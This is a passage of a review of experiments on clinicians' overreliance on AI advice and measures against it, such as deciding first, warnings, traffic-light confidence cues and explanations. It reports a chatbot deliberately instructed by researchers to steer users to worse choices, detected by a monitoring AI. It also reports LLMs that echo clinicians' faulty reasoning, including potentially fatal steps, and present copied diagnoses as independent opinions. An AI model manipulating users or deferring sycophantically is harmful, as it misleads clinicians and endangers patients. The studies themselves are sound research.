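The result closest to clinical work comes from a *Scientific Reports* paper by Vejandla and colleagues (2026), who tested forced reflection against biased AI advice about mental health emergencies. According to a summary by Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, three forcing interventions failed to reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into 373 participants' decisions about the risk of violence. The failure was most marked among people low in need for cognition, which fits the pattern from 2021. It is unclear from the summary whether the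 participants were clinicians, so the trial can't be counted as evidence about clinicians specifically.

An earlier experiment on the same kind of emergency suggests having the AI describe the case instead of recommending an action. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts decided whether to call for medical or police help for a person in a mental health crisis. Their decisions were unbiased without AI advice. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups chose the police more often if the person was an African-American or Muslim man. When the AI only attached a descriptive flag to the case, their decisions stayed unbiased. Participants did not have to pause or answer a question, so it may be easier to avoid giving people biased instructions than to get them to reason past them.

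#### Partial explanations

*Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), by de Jong, Paananen and colleagues, tests a gentler form of forced reflection, in which the AI gives only part of its explanation and the user has to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial explanation or no explanation.

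Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but Poonsiriwong and colleagues report that they worked less well than showing the complete solution. The cost-benefit account would predict this for tasks like these, since a complete solution is easier to check than part of one. It also suggests that withholding information to make people think can leave them without what they need to spot the error.

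#### Questions about an AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) studied longer AI output. They asked 214 people, recruited online, to review an AI's plan and draft for five office writing tasks, such as reorganising the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Before giving a final verdict, one group had to identify an assumption behind a step in the plan. Another picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it changed or failed. A third group did both, and a control group just clicked "Proceed".

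The group that looked for assumptions overlooked the fewest planted errors, and the what-if group overlooked the most. This was the only significant difference in overreliance between groups. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question was the most effective at reducing overreliance, but it was not significantly better than having no question.

The paper's statistical model makes the result harder to interpret. After adjusting for the task and for differences between participants, the odds of accurate feedback in the assumptions group were less than half those in the control group, which would mean that the question did harm. But the same model shows people doing better on the tasks with planted errors, although their raw scores on those tasks were worse. One explanation is that the model predicts inaccurate feedback and the paper mistakenly describes it as predicting accurate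 feedback. If so, the assumptions question did outperform the control. As it stands, the experiment is weak evidence in either direction.

Participants' opinions again did not match their performance. They rated the what-if question as more helpful, although those who answered it missed the most errors.

#### A warning with and without a written reply

Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the most direct test of whether forcing the reflection adds anything. They had 150 people in the United States plan a trip to Paris and research a work presentation with a chatbot. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to manipulate people at ten points in the two conversations. At one point, it praised a hotel warmly and described a cheaper, better-rated one in a single flat sentence. A separate AI monitored the conversation, and when it detected manipulation, a cartoon dog barked and displayed a warning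 with a question to think about.

One group of 30 saw a warning they could dismiss. Another 30 saw the same kind of warning but had to type a reply before continuing. Two more groups learned about manipulation beforehand, and a control group got no help.

| Group | Steered suggestions followed |
|---|---|
| No help | 71.7% |
| Warning, no reply needed | 53.7% |
| Warning, written reply required | 63.0% |

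Only the dismissible warning produced a significant improvement over no help. In the hotel example, half of the control group chose the worse hotel, compared with 13% of those who saw the dismissible warning. The researchers had predicted that requiring a reply would work best. The two warning groups did not differ significantly, so requiring a reply may not have done harm. With 30 people in each group, the experiment could also have missed a moderate benefit.

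Repetition may be part of the reason. Judging from the detection figures, people in the reply group had to answer about 13 warnings in 28 exchanges, roughly four of them where the researchers had planned no manipulation. Any text was enough to continue, so an annoyed participant could type a word and move on. O'Sullivan and Schofield suspected their doctors of doing much the same with the checklist.

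### Why some trials succeed and others fail

These trials differ in too many ways to isolate a single cause, but the kind of error seems to matter a great deal. A pause can only help someone who can recognise the mistake. In the nutrition experiment, people working alone chose the right ingredient about half the time on the questions the AI got wrong, so many of those who followed the AI could have done better by judging the meal themselves. The SLOW vignettes were much harder. Nearly all the doctors got one of them wrong with or without the checklist, and thinking for longer does little for someone who doesn't know the answer. This would also explain why deliberation helped residents but not students.

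Reflecting on a single case does not reveal bias. Calling the police may look defensible for any one patient, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares decisions across many patients. By this reasoning, forced reflection should help more when an AI scribe's note contradicts what the clinician has just heard than when a faint shadow on an image is hard for everyone to read.

This can't be the whole explanation, because people planning a trip could look up the hotels' ratings and the written reply still didn't help. But that experiment set a harder test. Poonsiriwong and colleagues compared a forced reply with a warning that already interrupted people at the right moment, whereas Buçinca and colleagues compared forced reflection with advice that appeared immediately and interrupted nobody. Perhaps most of the benefit comes from the interruption and the extra effort adds little.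 That would also fit with the 2021 finding that a 30-second wait worked about as well as a full first judgment.

The people who stayed in these trials may also have been unusually willing to make an effort. Buçinca and colleagues excluded 49 of their 260 recruits because they kept choosing ingredients that weren't on the plate, and O'Sullivan and Schofield lost most of their recruits. Excluding careless answers is reasonable in an experiment, but a hospital can't exclude its most distracted staff, who are the people it most needs to reach.

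The experiments were also all short. The nutrition task took 15 minutes on average and the office tasks about an hour. A radiologist might see the same prompt on every scan for years, and none of these trials measured how soon people stop taking it seriously.

Hardly any of this evidence comes from clinicians, and none of it shows that clinicians using a working medical AI tool catch more of its errors when they have to stop and reflect. Buçinca and colleagues tested lay people with a simulated AI. Ghosh and colleagues, and Poonsiriwong and colleagues, recruited members of the public online and used a general-purpose LLM with planted errors or planned manipulation. The older trials tested doctors and medical students without AI. The 438 clinicians who received biased advice about emergencies were not required to stop and reflect.

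## Experiments on when the AI's answer is shown

Buçinca and colleagues had some participants record their own answer before the AI's suggestion appeared. Other researchers have since tried this order with doctors. Software can easily enforce it by hiding the AI's answer until clinicians have entered their own.

Having clinicians record their own answer before they see the AI's is meant to prevent anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. A radiologist who has read "probably benign" beside a scan may look for features that fit and stop once she has found some. If she has to answer first, she must examine the scan no matter how much she trusts the tool, and if the AI then disagrees, she knows that at least one of them is wrong. In principle, this order counters both complacency and bias.

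A first judgment made before seeing the AI's answer protects the patient from a wrong answer only if that judgment is right and the clinician sticks to it. A clinician who sticks to a wrong first judgment when the AI is right rejects good advice.

| Arrangement | What the clinician does |
|---|---|
| AI-first | Reads the AI's answer, then gives their own. |
| Side by side | Sees the case and the AI's answer on one screen and judges once. |
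| AI-second | Records a judgment, sees the AI's answer, then keeps or changes the judgment. |
| On request | Works alone and opens the AI's answer only if they want it. |

Researchers often count the side-by-side arrangement as AI-first, since the clinician doesn't commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. Experiments have mostly compared either side-by-side or AI-first with AI-second.

### The trial of Everett and colleagues

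Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) report the most detailed trial with doctors in *From Tool to Teammate*. They recruited 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, of whom 39 were still in specialty training. Each physician had an hour to work through up to six vignettes based on real patients. For each vignette, they listed three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against, chose a final diagnosis and proposed up to three next steps. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from marked it on a 19-point scale.

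The AI was a version of GPT-4 with special instructions. It gave its own diagnoses and next steps, and could then compare them with the doctor's in a table, criticising both. The 27 doctors in the AI-first group pasted the case into the AI at the start. The 43 in the AI-second group first answered using conventional resources such as Google or UpToDate, a medical reference site. They then pasted the case and their answers into the AI, read its response, and kept or revised their answers.

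| | Cases | Average score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional resources only | 146 | 75% | n/a |
| AI-second | 146 | 82% | 688 seconds |
| AI-first | 108 | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 30 | 87% or 90% | n/a |

The doctors in the AI-second group scored 75% on their own first answers and 82% after they saw the AI's. Part of that rise could come from simply looking at the case again.

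The paper gives the AI's own score as 90% in the abstract and 87% in the results. It also gives a median of 89.5%, so the 90% is probably the rounded median and the 87% the mean. Neither figure differed significantly from the scores of doctors who used the AI.

The two orders did not differ significantly overall. The estimated difference was 3.0 points in favour of AI-first, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in favour of AI-second to 7.6 in favour of AI-first. Everett and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 10 points, so it is decent evidence against a large effect of order but could easily have missed a small one.

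The AI-first group scored significantly higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, the parts that would most directly affect a patient's care. The difference was 8.9 points (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16), or about a third of a mark on a four-mark subscale. This result is less certain than the overall comparison because it was one of several secondary outcomes. The statistical test also treated every case as independent although each doctor completed about four, which tends to make chance differences look significant. The journal version, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), describes the trial's findings as hypothesis-generating.

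### Why a strong AI hides the benefit of deciding first

The trial can't show whether deciding first protects doctors from AI errors, because the AI scored higher than doctors working without it and the researchers planted no errors in its output. A doctor who copied every AI answer would have scored very well, probably better than a careful colleague who overruled a few good suggestions. Showing the AI's answer first may therefore have raised scores only by making doctors more deferential. In the accuracy formula, the share of AI errors that doctors correct has hardly any effect on the total when the AI is nearly always right.

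The AI made some mistakes. One doctor in the AI-first group noticed that it had reported a fever in a patient whose recorded temperature, 99.6 °F (37.6 °C), was below the usual threshold. Everett and colleagues leave for future work the question of how doctors react to such errors.

In the AI-second group, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after the doctor saw the AI's answer and fell in 12. Some doctors evidently abandoned good decisions after seeing the AI's answer, even though they had decided first. The AI-first group has no matching count because those doctors had no earlier answer to compare with. A trial of whether deciding first protects doctors from the AI's errors would need enough cases where the AI is wrong, planted or selected, and a separate score for them.

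### When the AI follows the clinician

Everett and colleagues also found that the AI's second opinion was less independent than they had intended. They had instructed the model to analyse the case before considering what the doctor had written, but while running the sessions, one of the researchers noticed that it did not seem to do so.

The team then compared 29 AI responses from each group with the initial diagnoses of doctors in the AI-second group. If the AI had followed its instructions, the overlap should have been similar whether or not it had received the doctor's answers. All three of the doctor's diagnoses appeared in 1 of the 29 responses (3%) when the AI had not received them and in 14 of 29 (48%) when it had. For next steps, complete overlap rose from 24% to 52%. The samples came from only two vignettes, and the researchers did the analysis after seeing the transcripts, but the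 difference in diagnoses is unlikely to be due to chance.

Doctors are likely to take an AI's agreement as confirmation. If a doctor suspects pneumonia and the AI independently suggests it too, the diagnosis becomes more likely. But the agreement is weak evidence if the AI took the diagnosis from the doctor's note, and the doctor can't easily tell whether it did. Showing the AI's answer after the doctor's own assessment can then make the doctor more confident in a mistake.

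Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, tested how much harm this does. They ran 61 difficult published cases through 21 versions of eight LLMs, 20 times each. The models answered alone, after reading an expert's reasoning, or after reading the reasoning of a simulated clinician whose list of possible diagnoses left out the correct one.

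Expert reasoning raised the share of answers that included the right diagnosis by an average of 20.4 percentage points, though some of that gain came from the models repeating what the expert had written. Faulty reasoning lowered the share by an average of 5.4 points, and the drop was statistically significant in 14 of the 21 model versions. GPT-4o's share fell by 29.8 points, while the versions of Gemini 3 Pro with the most reasoning barely changed. Expert raters considered some of the clinician's suggested next steps potentially fatal. GPT-4o repeated 78% of these at least once in its 20 runs, compared with 11% for Gemini 3 Pro on its highest reasoning setting.

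A model that rarely gives in to bad arguments may also reject valid corrections. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible wrong diagnosis, GPT-4o abandoned a correct answer 97% of the time. The reasoning versions of GPT-5 did so only about 6% or 7% of the time, but they also accepted a valid correction only about a quarter of the time. Clinicians who discuss a disagreement with the AI may therefore learn more about how readily it changes its answers than about the patient.

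For the most compliant models, Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the AI's diagnoses before entering the clinician's reasoning. The clinician doesn't have to read those diagnoses first, because the software could store the clinician's judgment, send the AI only the case and then show both answers, so that neither influences the other. Some doctors in Everett's AI-second group did something similar by mistake when they pasted in only the vignette. This counted as a breach of the trial's instructions, but it should have given them a more independent second opinion.

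Clinicians who have to give the AI their own reasoning can help it by saying they are unsure. Adding a sentence such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" restored the accuracy GPT-5 had lost when given faulty reasoning and preserved the benefit of expert reasoning. The models in these tests are no longer the newest, so a hospital would have to repeat the comparison with the model it uses.

### Doctors and skin images

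*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two orders in an experiment that did include wrong AI answers. Nature Medicine published the study in August 2026. In one part, 623 lay people judged whether 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole, and the AI was wrong about two of them. In the other, 153 primary care physicians named the skin disease in 12 images, and the AI got two or three wrong. The researchers randomly assigned the order and the kind of explanation shown with the AI's answer. One kind was written by an LLM.

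Every participant judged each image twice. In the AI-second order, participants judged alone and then again with the AI's answer. In the AI-first order, they judged the image with the AI's answer showing, then reconsidered after the software hid the answer. Judging twice made the effort similar in both groups, but most clinical software leaves the AI's answer on the screen. Reconsidering without the answer may have weakened any anchoring.

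Final accuracy did not differ significantly with the order in either group. The difference was about half a percentage point among lay people and two points among physicians. For physicians, the confidence interval reaches nine points in one direction, so the experiment does not rule out an effect that would matter in practice.

Xu and colleagues did find more deference when participants saw the AI's answer first. They called participants deferential if they were correct only on images where the AI was also correct. Among lay people, showing the AI's answer first raised the share of deferential participants by 8.4 percentage points on average, but this increase was not significant after adjustment for other differences. Among physicians, the largest increase was 19 points, with the LLM's explanations.

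The 19-point increase should be treated with care because it corresponds to only three or four people. The 153 physicians were split across eight combinations of order and explanation, with about 19 in each. The "deferential" label is also crude. Without the AI, physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time. At that rate, a physician who ignored the AI would fail on both images the AI got wrong almost 80% of the time, and could be counted as deferential. This applies to both orders, so it doesn't explain the increase, but it makes the measure noisy.

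Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from the lead author's department, concludes that doctors' ability to catch AI errors "depends on thinking for themselves first". The accuracy results do not support a claim that strong. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that the researchers propose making users give a diagnosis first and then having the AI suggest other conditions to consider. The experiment did not test this design, in which the AI adds possibilities instead of giving an answer.

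Other recent imaging studies provide less evidence about order because they did not vary it. Rosbach and colleagues, for example, had all their pathology experts work without AI first.

### Practising alone first

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, expected that people who had first done a task alone would be better at resisting an AI's errors. In their third experiment, 197 people recruited online looked at images of coloured squares, which they were told were tissue samples, and classified them as positive or negative for a fictitious disease by judging which of two colours was more common. Half classified 40 images alone and then 40 with a simulated AI, and the others started with the AI. The AI was wrong on all ten images with a particular 40/60 mix of colours and right on the other 30.

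| Errors on the 40/60 images | First 40 images | Second 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| Alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |
| With AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |

Practising first without the AI gave no visible protection against its wrong advice. People who had classified these images almost perfectly on their own began to make errors as soon as the AI gave wrong advice, and they made them as often as people who had started with the AI. About 81% of participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice, so ignorance of its flaws doesn't explain the errors.

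Participants worked through a separate block of images without the AI instead of answering each image before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment does not test the AI-second order as a hospital would use it. Working through cases without the AI in the morning might not protect a doctor in the afternoon, even if making a first judgment on each case would.

The results from the group that started with the AI are more troubling for the AI-second order. After the AI was switched off, these participants went on making its mistakes. They also classified an average of 3.7 out of five balanced images, which have no right answer, in the direction of its bias, compared with 2.7 in the group that had started alone. A first judgment is supposed to be independent of the AI, but a clinician who has used a biased tool for months may already have absorbed its bias. We don't know whether this happens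 to trained doctors. The participants had no medical knowledge to fall back on and had learned the rule for the fictitious disease only minutes earlier.

### How firmly doctors hold to a first judgment

In *Assessing the impact of AI on physician decision-making for mental health treatment* (2025), Ryan, Yang and colleagues asked 420 US primary care physicians about a patient with symptoms of depression or attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). Each physician first judged whether the patient was a good candidate for an antidepressant or, in the ADHD version, for a referral. They then read about an AI tool, received its recommendation (which the researchers had chosen at random), and made a final decision.

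| Physician's first judgment | Changed decision when AI advised treatment or referral | Changed decision when AI advised against it |
|---|---|---|
| Good candidate | 4.6% | 21.6% |
| Not a good candidate | 66.7% | 18.2% |

Two-thirds of the physicians who had decided against treatment or referral reversed themselves when the AI recommended it, even though they had already recorded their judgment. Those who had decided in favour were much less likely to change their decision. Ryan and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because ignoring an explicit recommendation to act feels riskier, both legally and medically.

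Not all the changes were due to the AI's advice. Among physicians who had decided against treatment or referral, 18.2% changed their minds even when the AI's recommendation matched their decision. The difference between that figure and 66.7%, about 48 points, is a better estimate of the recommendation's effect. All the physicians made a decision before seeing the AI's answer, so the experiment can't show whether more would have followed it if they had seen it first. The experiment also didn't assess whether either decision was right, so some of the reversals may have been improvements.

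The physicians seemed to underestimate the AI's influence. Of those who first decided against treatment or referral and then received the opposite advice, only 26.7% said they would have made a different final decision without the AI. Recording doctors' first judgments is therefore useful even if it doesn't change what they decide, because a hospital can compare first and final answers to see how often the tool changes decisions. It could not reliably learn this by asking its doctors.

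Specialists working in their own field can be much more reluctant to change their answers. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's answers beside the image, and the others had to record their own answers first. Those who answered first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They rarely revised their answers when it disagreed, and they found it less useful.

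The AI was more accurate than the radiologists, so this independence made them less accurate than those who saw the answers side by side. The difference was marginal because the side-by-side group also followed the AI's errors. Anchoring was minimal for critical or life-threatening findings, which suggests that radiologists already examine these most carefully.

A less obvious drawback is that radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's answer were less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Deciding first is meant to bring out such disagreements as a warning, but these radiologists tended to resolve them by keeping their own answer.

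Differences in expertise and effort may explain why the radiologists responded differently from Ryan's physicians. The radiologists were reading the kind of image they read for a living, and revising their answers meant going back over a long list of findings. The physicians made a single decision about a mental health problem, with an AI that seemed to offer specialist knowledge. Neither study tested this explanation, but it suggests that clinicians are most likely to stick to a first judgment when it is detailed and they feel sure of the subject.

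### What it costs to decide first

In Everett's trial, the AI-second order took 57 seconds longer per case, but the difference was not significant. When the analysis excluded the six doctors who had not followed the instructions, all in the AI-second group, the difference grew to 92 seconds and became significant. At 20 such cases a day, a doctor would spend 19 to 31 extra minutes. But the vignettes required written evidence for and against three diagnoses, and a one-click first judgment should take far less time. Fogliato and colleagues found that their two groups of radiologists took about the same time.

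The harm from refusing good advice depends on how accurate the AI is compared with the clinician. Suppose that a doctor working alone is right in 75% of cases and an AI in 90%, and that their errors are unrelated. In 100 cases, the doctor will be right and the AI wrong in 7.5, while the AI will be right and the doctor wrong in 22.5, so a doctor who always keeps to the first judgment does much worse than one who always switches. If the AI's accuracy drops to 60%, perhaps because the hospital has bought a new scanner, the figures become 30 and 15, and the doctor is right in two-thirds of the cases where only one of them is.

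Doctors can do better than either rule if they can tell when the AI is wrong in a disagreement, but recording a first judgment doesn't teach them to do that. A second clinician could review important disagreements. Xu and colleagues suggest requesting this review automatically when the AI's answer substantially changes a clinician's initial assessment. The veterinary study gives a reason to request it also when the clinician keeps their initial assessment despite the AI's disagreement.

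## Experiments on warnings, confidence signals and explanations

Recording a first judgment takes effort on every case, including the large majority that the AI gets right. Information shown beside the AI's output could save much of that effort by helping clinicians identify which cases need a closer look. For example, a radiologist with 60 scans to report could read most of the AI's findings at her normal pace and slow down for the six with a low confidence rating.

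A confidence signal differs from case to case, so it can direct the clinician's attention to particular outputs. A general warning that the AI makes mistakes is the same for every case, so it may lower trust in the tool but doesn't show which outputs are wrong. An explanation gives reasons for the AI's answer, but the clinician still has to judge whether they are sound.

How much a signal helps depends on how accurate it is. Suppose an AI makes errors in 50 of 1,000 cases, and a red light appears on 80% of the errors and 10% of the correct outputs. It will appear in 135 cases, 40 of them errors. Clinicians who check only those cases, about a seventh of the total, can catch up to 80% of the errors. But the other ten errors will have no red light, and clinicians may check outputs without one even less carefully than before.

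### The traffic-light trial

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested a signal of this kind in a randomised trial with 72 physicians. All had been trained to use LLMs, as had those in the team's earlier trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. Under the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, participants needed a Pakistani medical licence and at least ten hours of instruction, including practice in judging an LLM's output.

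Each physician worked through six vignettes and could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each one. The researchers had deliberately put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The other group also saw two cues:

- **Benchmark accuracy.** The panel displayed ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, to give physicians a realistic idea of how often it errs.
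- **A rating of the recommendation.** A number and a red, orange or green light showed how confident three LLMs were, on average, that this particular recommendation was right.

According to the registration, the three LLMs were Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 itself. The light was red if their average confidence was below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, green if it was 100% and orange in between. Even a green light came with a standard safety warning.

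Reviewers scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. The rubric covered the list of possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final diagnosis and the next steps. According to the trial's abstract, the group with the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

This is the only experiment described so far in which a measure against automation bias clearly improved the work of doctors using an AI. But the confidence interval is wide, so the true benefit could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

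### What the trial leaves open

The 7.6 points are an overall difference, so they don't show how the cues affected scores on flawed and sound recommendations separately. If the score averages all six vignettes, physicians could have gained about 15 points on the flawed recommendations with no change on the sound ones, or gained 20 on the flawed ones and lost 5 on the sound ones by doubting good advice. Outside the trial, an AI errs far less than half the time. With errors in 5% of cases, the first pattern would raise the average score by 0.8 points, while the second would lower it by 3.7.

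The trial also cannot separate the effects of the two cues, because the same physicians saw both. The light seems more likely to have caused the difference, since the benchmark figure was the same for good and bad recommendations. But a reminder that ChatGPT makes mistakes may be quite useful when half of its advice is wrong. A third group that saw only the benchmark figure would have helped settle this.

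It is also unclear whether the physicians thought harder about the red cases or just followed the light. The light is itself advice from AI models, and a physician who rejected every red recommendation without thinking could have looked careful. That habit would work much worse in a clinic. With the invented 80% and 10% rates from above, 89% of red lights would mark a real error if half of the recommendations were flawed, as in the trial. If only 5% were flawed, only 30% of red lights would mark a real error, and a physician who rejected everything red would discard more than two sound recommendations for each flawed one.

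A green light on a wrong recommendation could be worse than no light, because the doctor would think that several models had confirmed it. The trial may make this danger look smaller than it is, because the researchers planted the errors and the rating models were judging mistakes they might never have made themselves. In a clinic, GPT-5.1 would have to spot its own errors, and models trained on similar texts may well accept the same wrong answer. Researchers could test how doctors respond by showing some of them a deliberately wrong rating.

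Experiments elsewhere give mixed support for confidence signals. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI systems answering questions together, cites earlier medical work in which confidence scores improved diagnostic accuracy. But in its own experiment, the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to the AI's answer. The paper also notes that modern models are often confident when they are wrong. Qazi and colleagues averaged the ratings of three models to reduce this problem, which should help with errors specific to one model but not with errors that all three share.

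### Telling people that the AI makes mistakes

A warning takes much less work than a case-by-case rating because someone only has to write it once. In their 2023 experiments, Vicente and Matute found that people followed an AI's wrong labels on images they could classify almost perfectly on their own. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition of AI bias*, Vicente and Matute (2026) tested whether a warning beforehand would prevent this.

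The participants were 175 university students in the first experiment and 441 people recruited online in the other two. They were not clinicians. The task was much the same as in 2023. Participants classified 60 images with labels from a simulated AI, which was wrong only on the ten images with a particular mix of colours. They then classified 25 more images without the AI.

In the first experiment, one group read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and a third read nothing about accuracy. In the second, half the participants read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The third experiment repeated the second and added a group that read the warning but never had the AI's help.

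| What participants were told | Errors on the mix the AI got wrong, first 60 images | Errors on the same mix, AI switched off |
|---|---|---|
| *Experiment 1:* nothing about accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| *Experiment 2:* no warning | about 30% | about 28% |
| General warning | about 17% | about 14% |
| *Experiment 3:* no warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning | 32% | 15% |
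| General warning, never had AI help | 4% | 6% |

Vicente and Matute recommend telling users the error rate instead of the accuracy. The "20% wrong" group did better than the "80% correct" group, but not significantly. It did do significantly better than the group told nothing, though only in the second half of the AI-assisted images. Stating the error rate costs a hospital nothing, so it may be worth doing anyway, but it would be unwise to rely on it.

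The general warning also had uneven effects, cutting errors by more than two-fifths in the second experiment but making no significant difference in the third while the AI was on. After the AI was switched off, people who had read the warning made fewer errors than those who hadn't, but that difference was not significant either.

Even with the warning, participants who used the AI made more errors than those who worked alone. They got 32% of the crucial images wrong, compared with 4% for participants without the AI. Across all 60 images, their error rate was about 6%, compared with about 3% for those working alone.

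As in 2023, ignorance of the AI's flaws doesn't seem to be the main problem. In the first experiment, the participants who were told nothing estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time, close to the true 17%, yet they followed its errors the most. The "20% wrong" message didn't lead people to reject more of the AI's correct labels, which is encouraging, but anyone could see that those labels were right. A warning might make a radiologist doubt a correct finding that she can't confirm by eye, such as a faint shadow in a lung.

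The closest test with clinicians also found no benefit. Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists’ decisions*, asked 92 radiologists to rate both breasts in 15 mammograms, with AI suggestions that were wrong for 8 of the 30 breasts. The radiologists first watched a video about AI's pitfalls, its strengths or both, or watched no video. Diagnostic errors did not differ significantly between these groups. Overall, radiologists were right 78% of the time when the AI was right and 28% when it was wrong. The researchers split the radiologists into seven groups, some to test explanations, so they could have missed a moderate effect of the videos.

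### Flags instead of recommendations

Another approach is to change how the AI's output is presented. Adam and colleagues compared two ways of presenting the same output in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, the experiment in which a biased AI led clinicians to call the police more often for some groups of men. Participants read eight summaries of calls to a fictitious crisis line. Some saw a recommendation, such as "our model thinks you should call for police help". Others saw only a flag that the call carried a risk of violence.

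The researchers randomly varied the man's race and religion while keeping the emergency the same. The table gives their results for clinicians as odds ratios, where 1 means no effect and numbers above 1 mean more calls to the police.

| What the AI showed | Effect of the man being African-American | Effect of the AI's recommendation or flag |
|---|---|---|
| Biased recommendation | 1.54 | 2.82 |
| Biased flag | 1.12 | 0.87 |
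| Unbiased recommendation | 0.72 | 2.74 |
| Unbiased flag | 0.99 | 1.57 |

The right-hand column suggests that flags did less harm because clinicians paid less attention to them. A recommendation to call the police nearly tripled the odds that clinicians would do so, whether or not the AI was biased. A biased flag had no clear effect, and an unbiased flag had less influence than an unbiased recommendation. A hospital that switches to flags may therefore lose some of the benefit of a good tool while protecting itself against a bad one.

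Clinicians may have been more discerning than that. They followed the unbiased flag to some extent and ignored the biased one, as appropriate reliance would require. Adam and colleagues suggest that the biased AI flagged so many calls that clinicians stopped finding it reasonable. But the confidence intervals for the two flags overlap, and non-experts did not clearly follow either. The intervals for the effect of race under a biased recommendation and a biased flag also overlap, so the evidence that flags reduced bias is weaker than the evidence that they reduced the AI's influence.

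Flags also suit only some tools. A triage system can report a risk and leave the decision open, but an AI scribe has to write a complete note.

### Two trials of explanations that seem to disagree

Vasconcelos and colleagues found that explanations can reduce overreliance when they make an error easy to see, such as a route that passes through a maze wall. Two trials with clinicians appear to conflict on whether this works in medicine.

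#### Heatmaps and a biased model

Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published the first of these experiments in JAMA in 2023. According to Malcom and Smith's account for the university, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure from vignettes. An AI rated whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The Hospitalist reports that 226 of the clinicians also received explanations and 231 did not. The explanations were heatmaps that coloured the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the AI.

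Inside Precision Medicine's *Clinicians struggle to spot biases in AI diagnostic model despite explanatory data* reports that each clinician diagnosed two cases alone and six with AI, three of those six with a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap could highlight low bone density, a sign of age, not pneumonia, so a clinician who understood the heatmap had a chance to spot the bias.

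Clinicians working alone were right about 73% of the time. The ordinary AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Healthcare Dive reports that heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of those points, which was not statistically significant. It also reports that nearly 67% of the participants hadn't known that AI models could be systematically biased.

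#### Written reasoning from an LLM

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output, with its mistakes left in, in one of three formats: a short answer with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

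Radiologists who saw the step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without AI, 7.2 points more accurate than those with the short answer and 9.7 points more accurate than those with the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped radiologists identify and correct GPT-4's errors, but their figures on wrong diagnoses only partly support this.

| Format of GPT-4's output | GPT-4's own accuracy | How often radiologists followed its wrong diagnoses |
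|---|---|---|
| Short answer | 75% | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |
| List of five diagnoses | 65% for the first on the list | 63.3% to 80.0% |

In each range, the first figure is for outputs with correct explanations and the second is for outputs with incorrect ones. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with the short answer. They followed them more often with the list, so the reasoning looks protective only when compared with the list.

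Much of the advantage of step-by-step reasoning over the short answer may have come from GPT-4 being right more often. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, or one more correct case out of 20, which could account for up to 5 of the 7.2 points. When Spitzer and colleagues looked only at cases where GPT-4's correctness was the same in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect. A statistical model that adjusted for the correctness of GPT-4's output did find an advantage, so the reasoning itself may still have helped. The radiologists who saw the reasoning were also slightly more likely to follow correct diagnoses.

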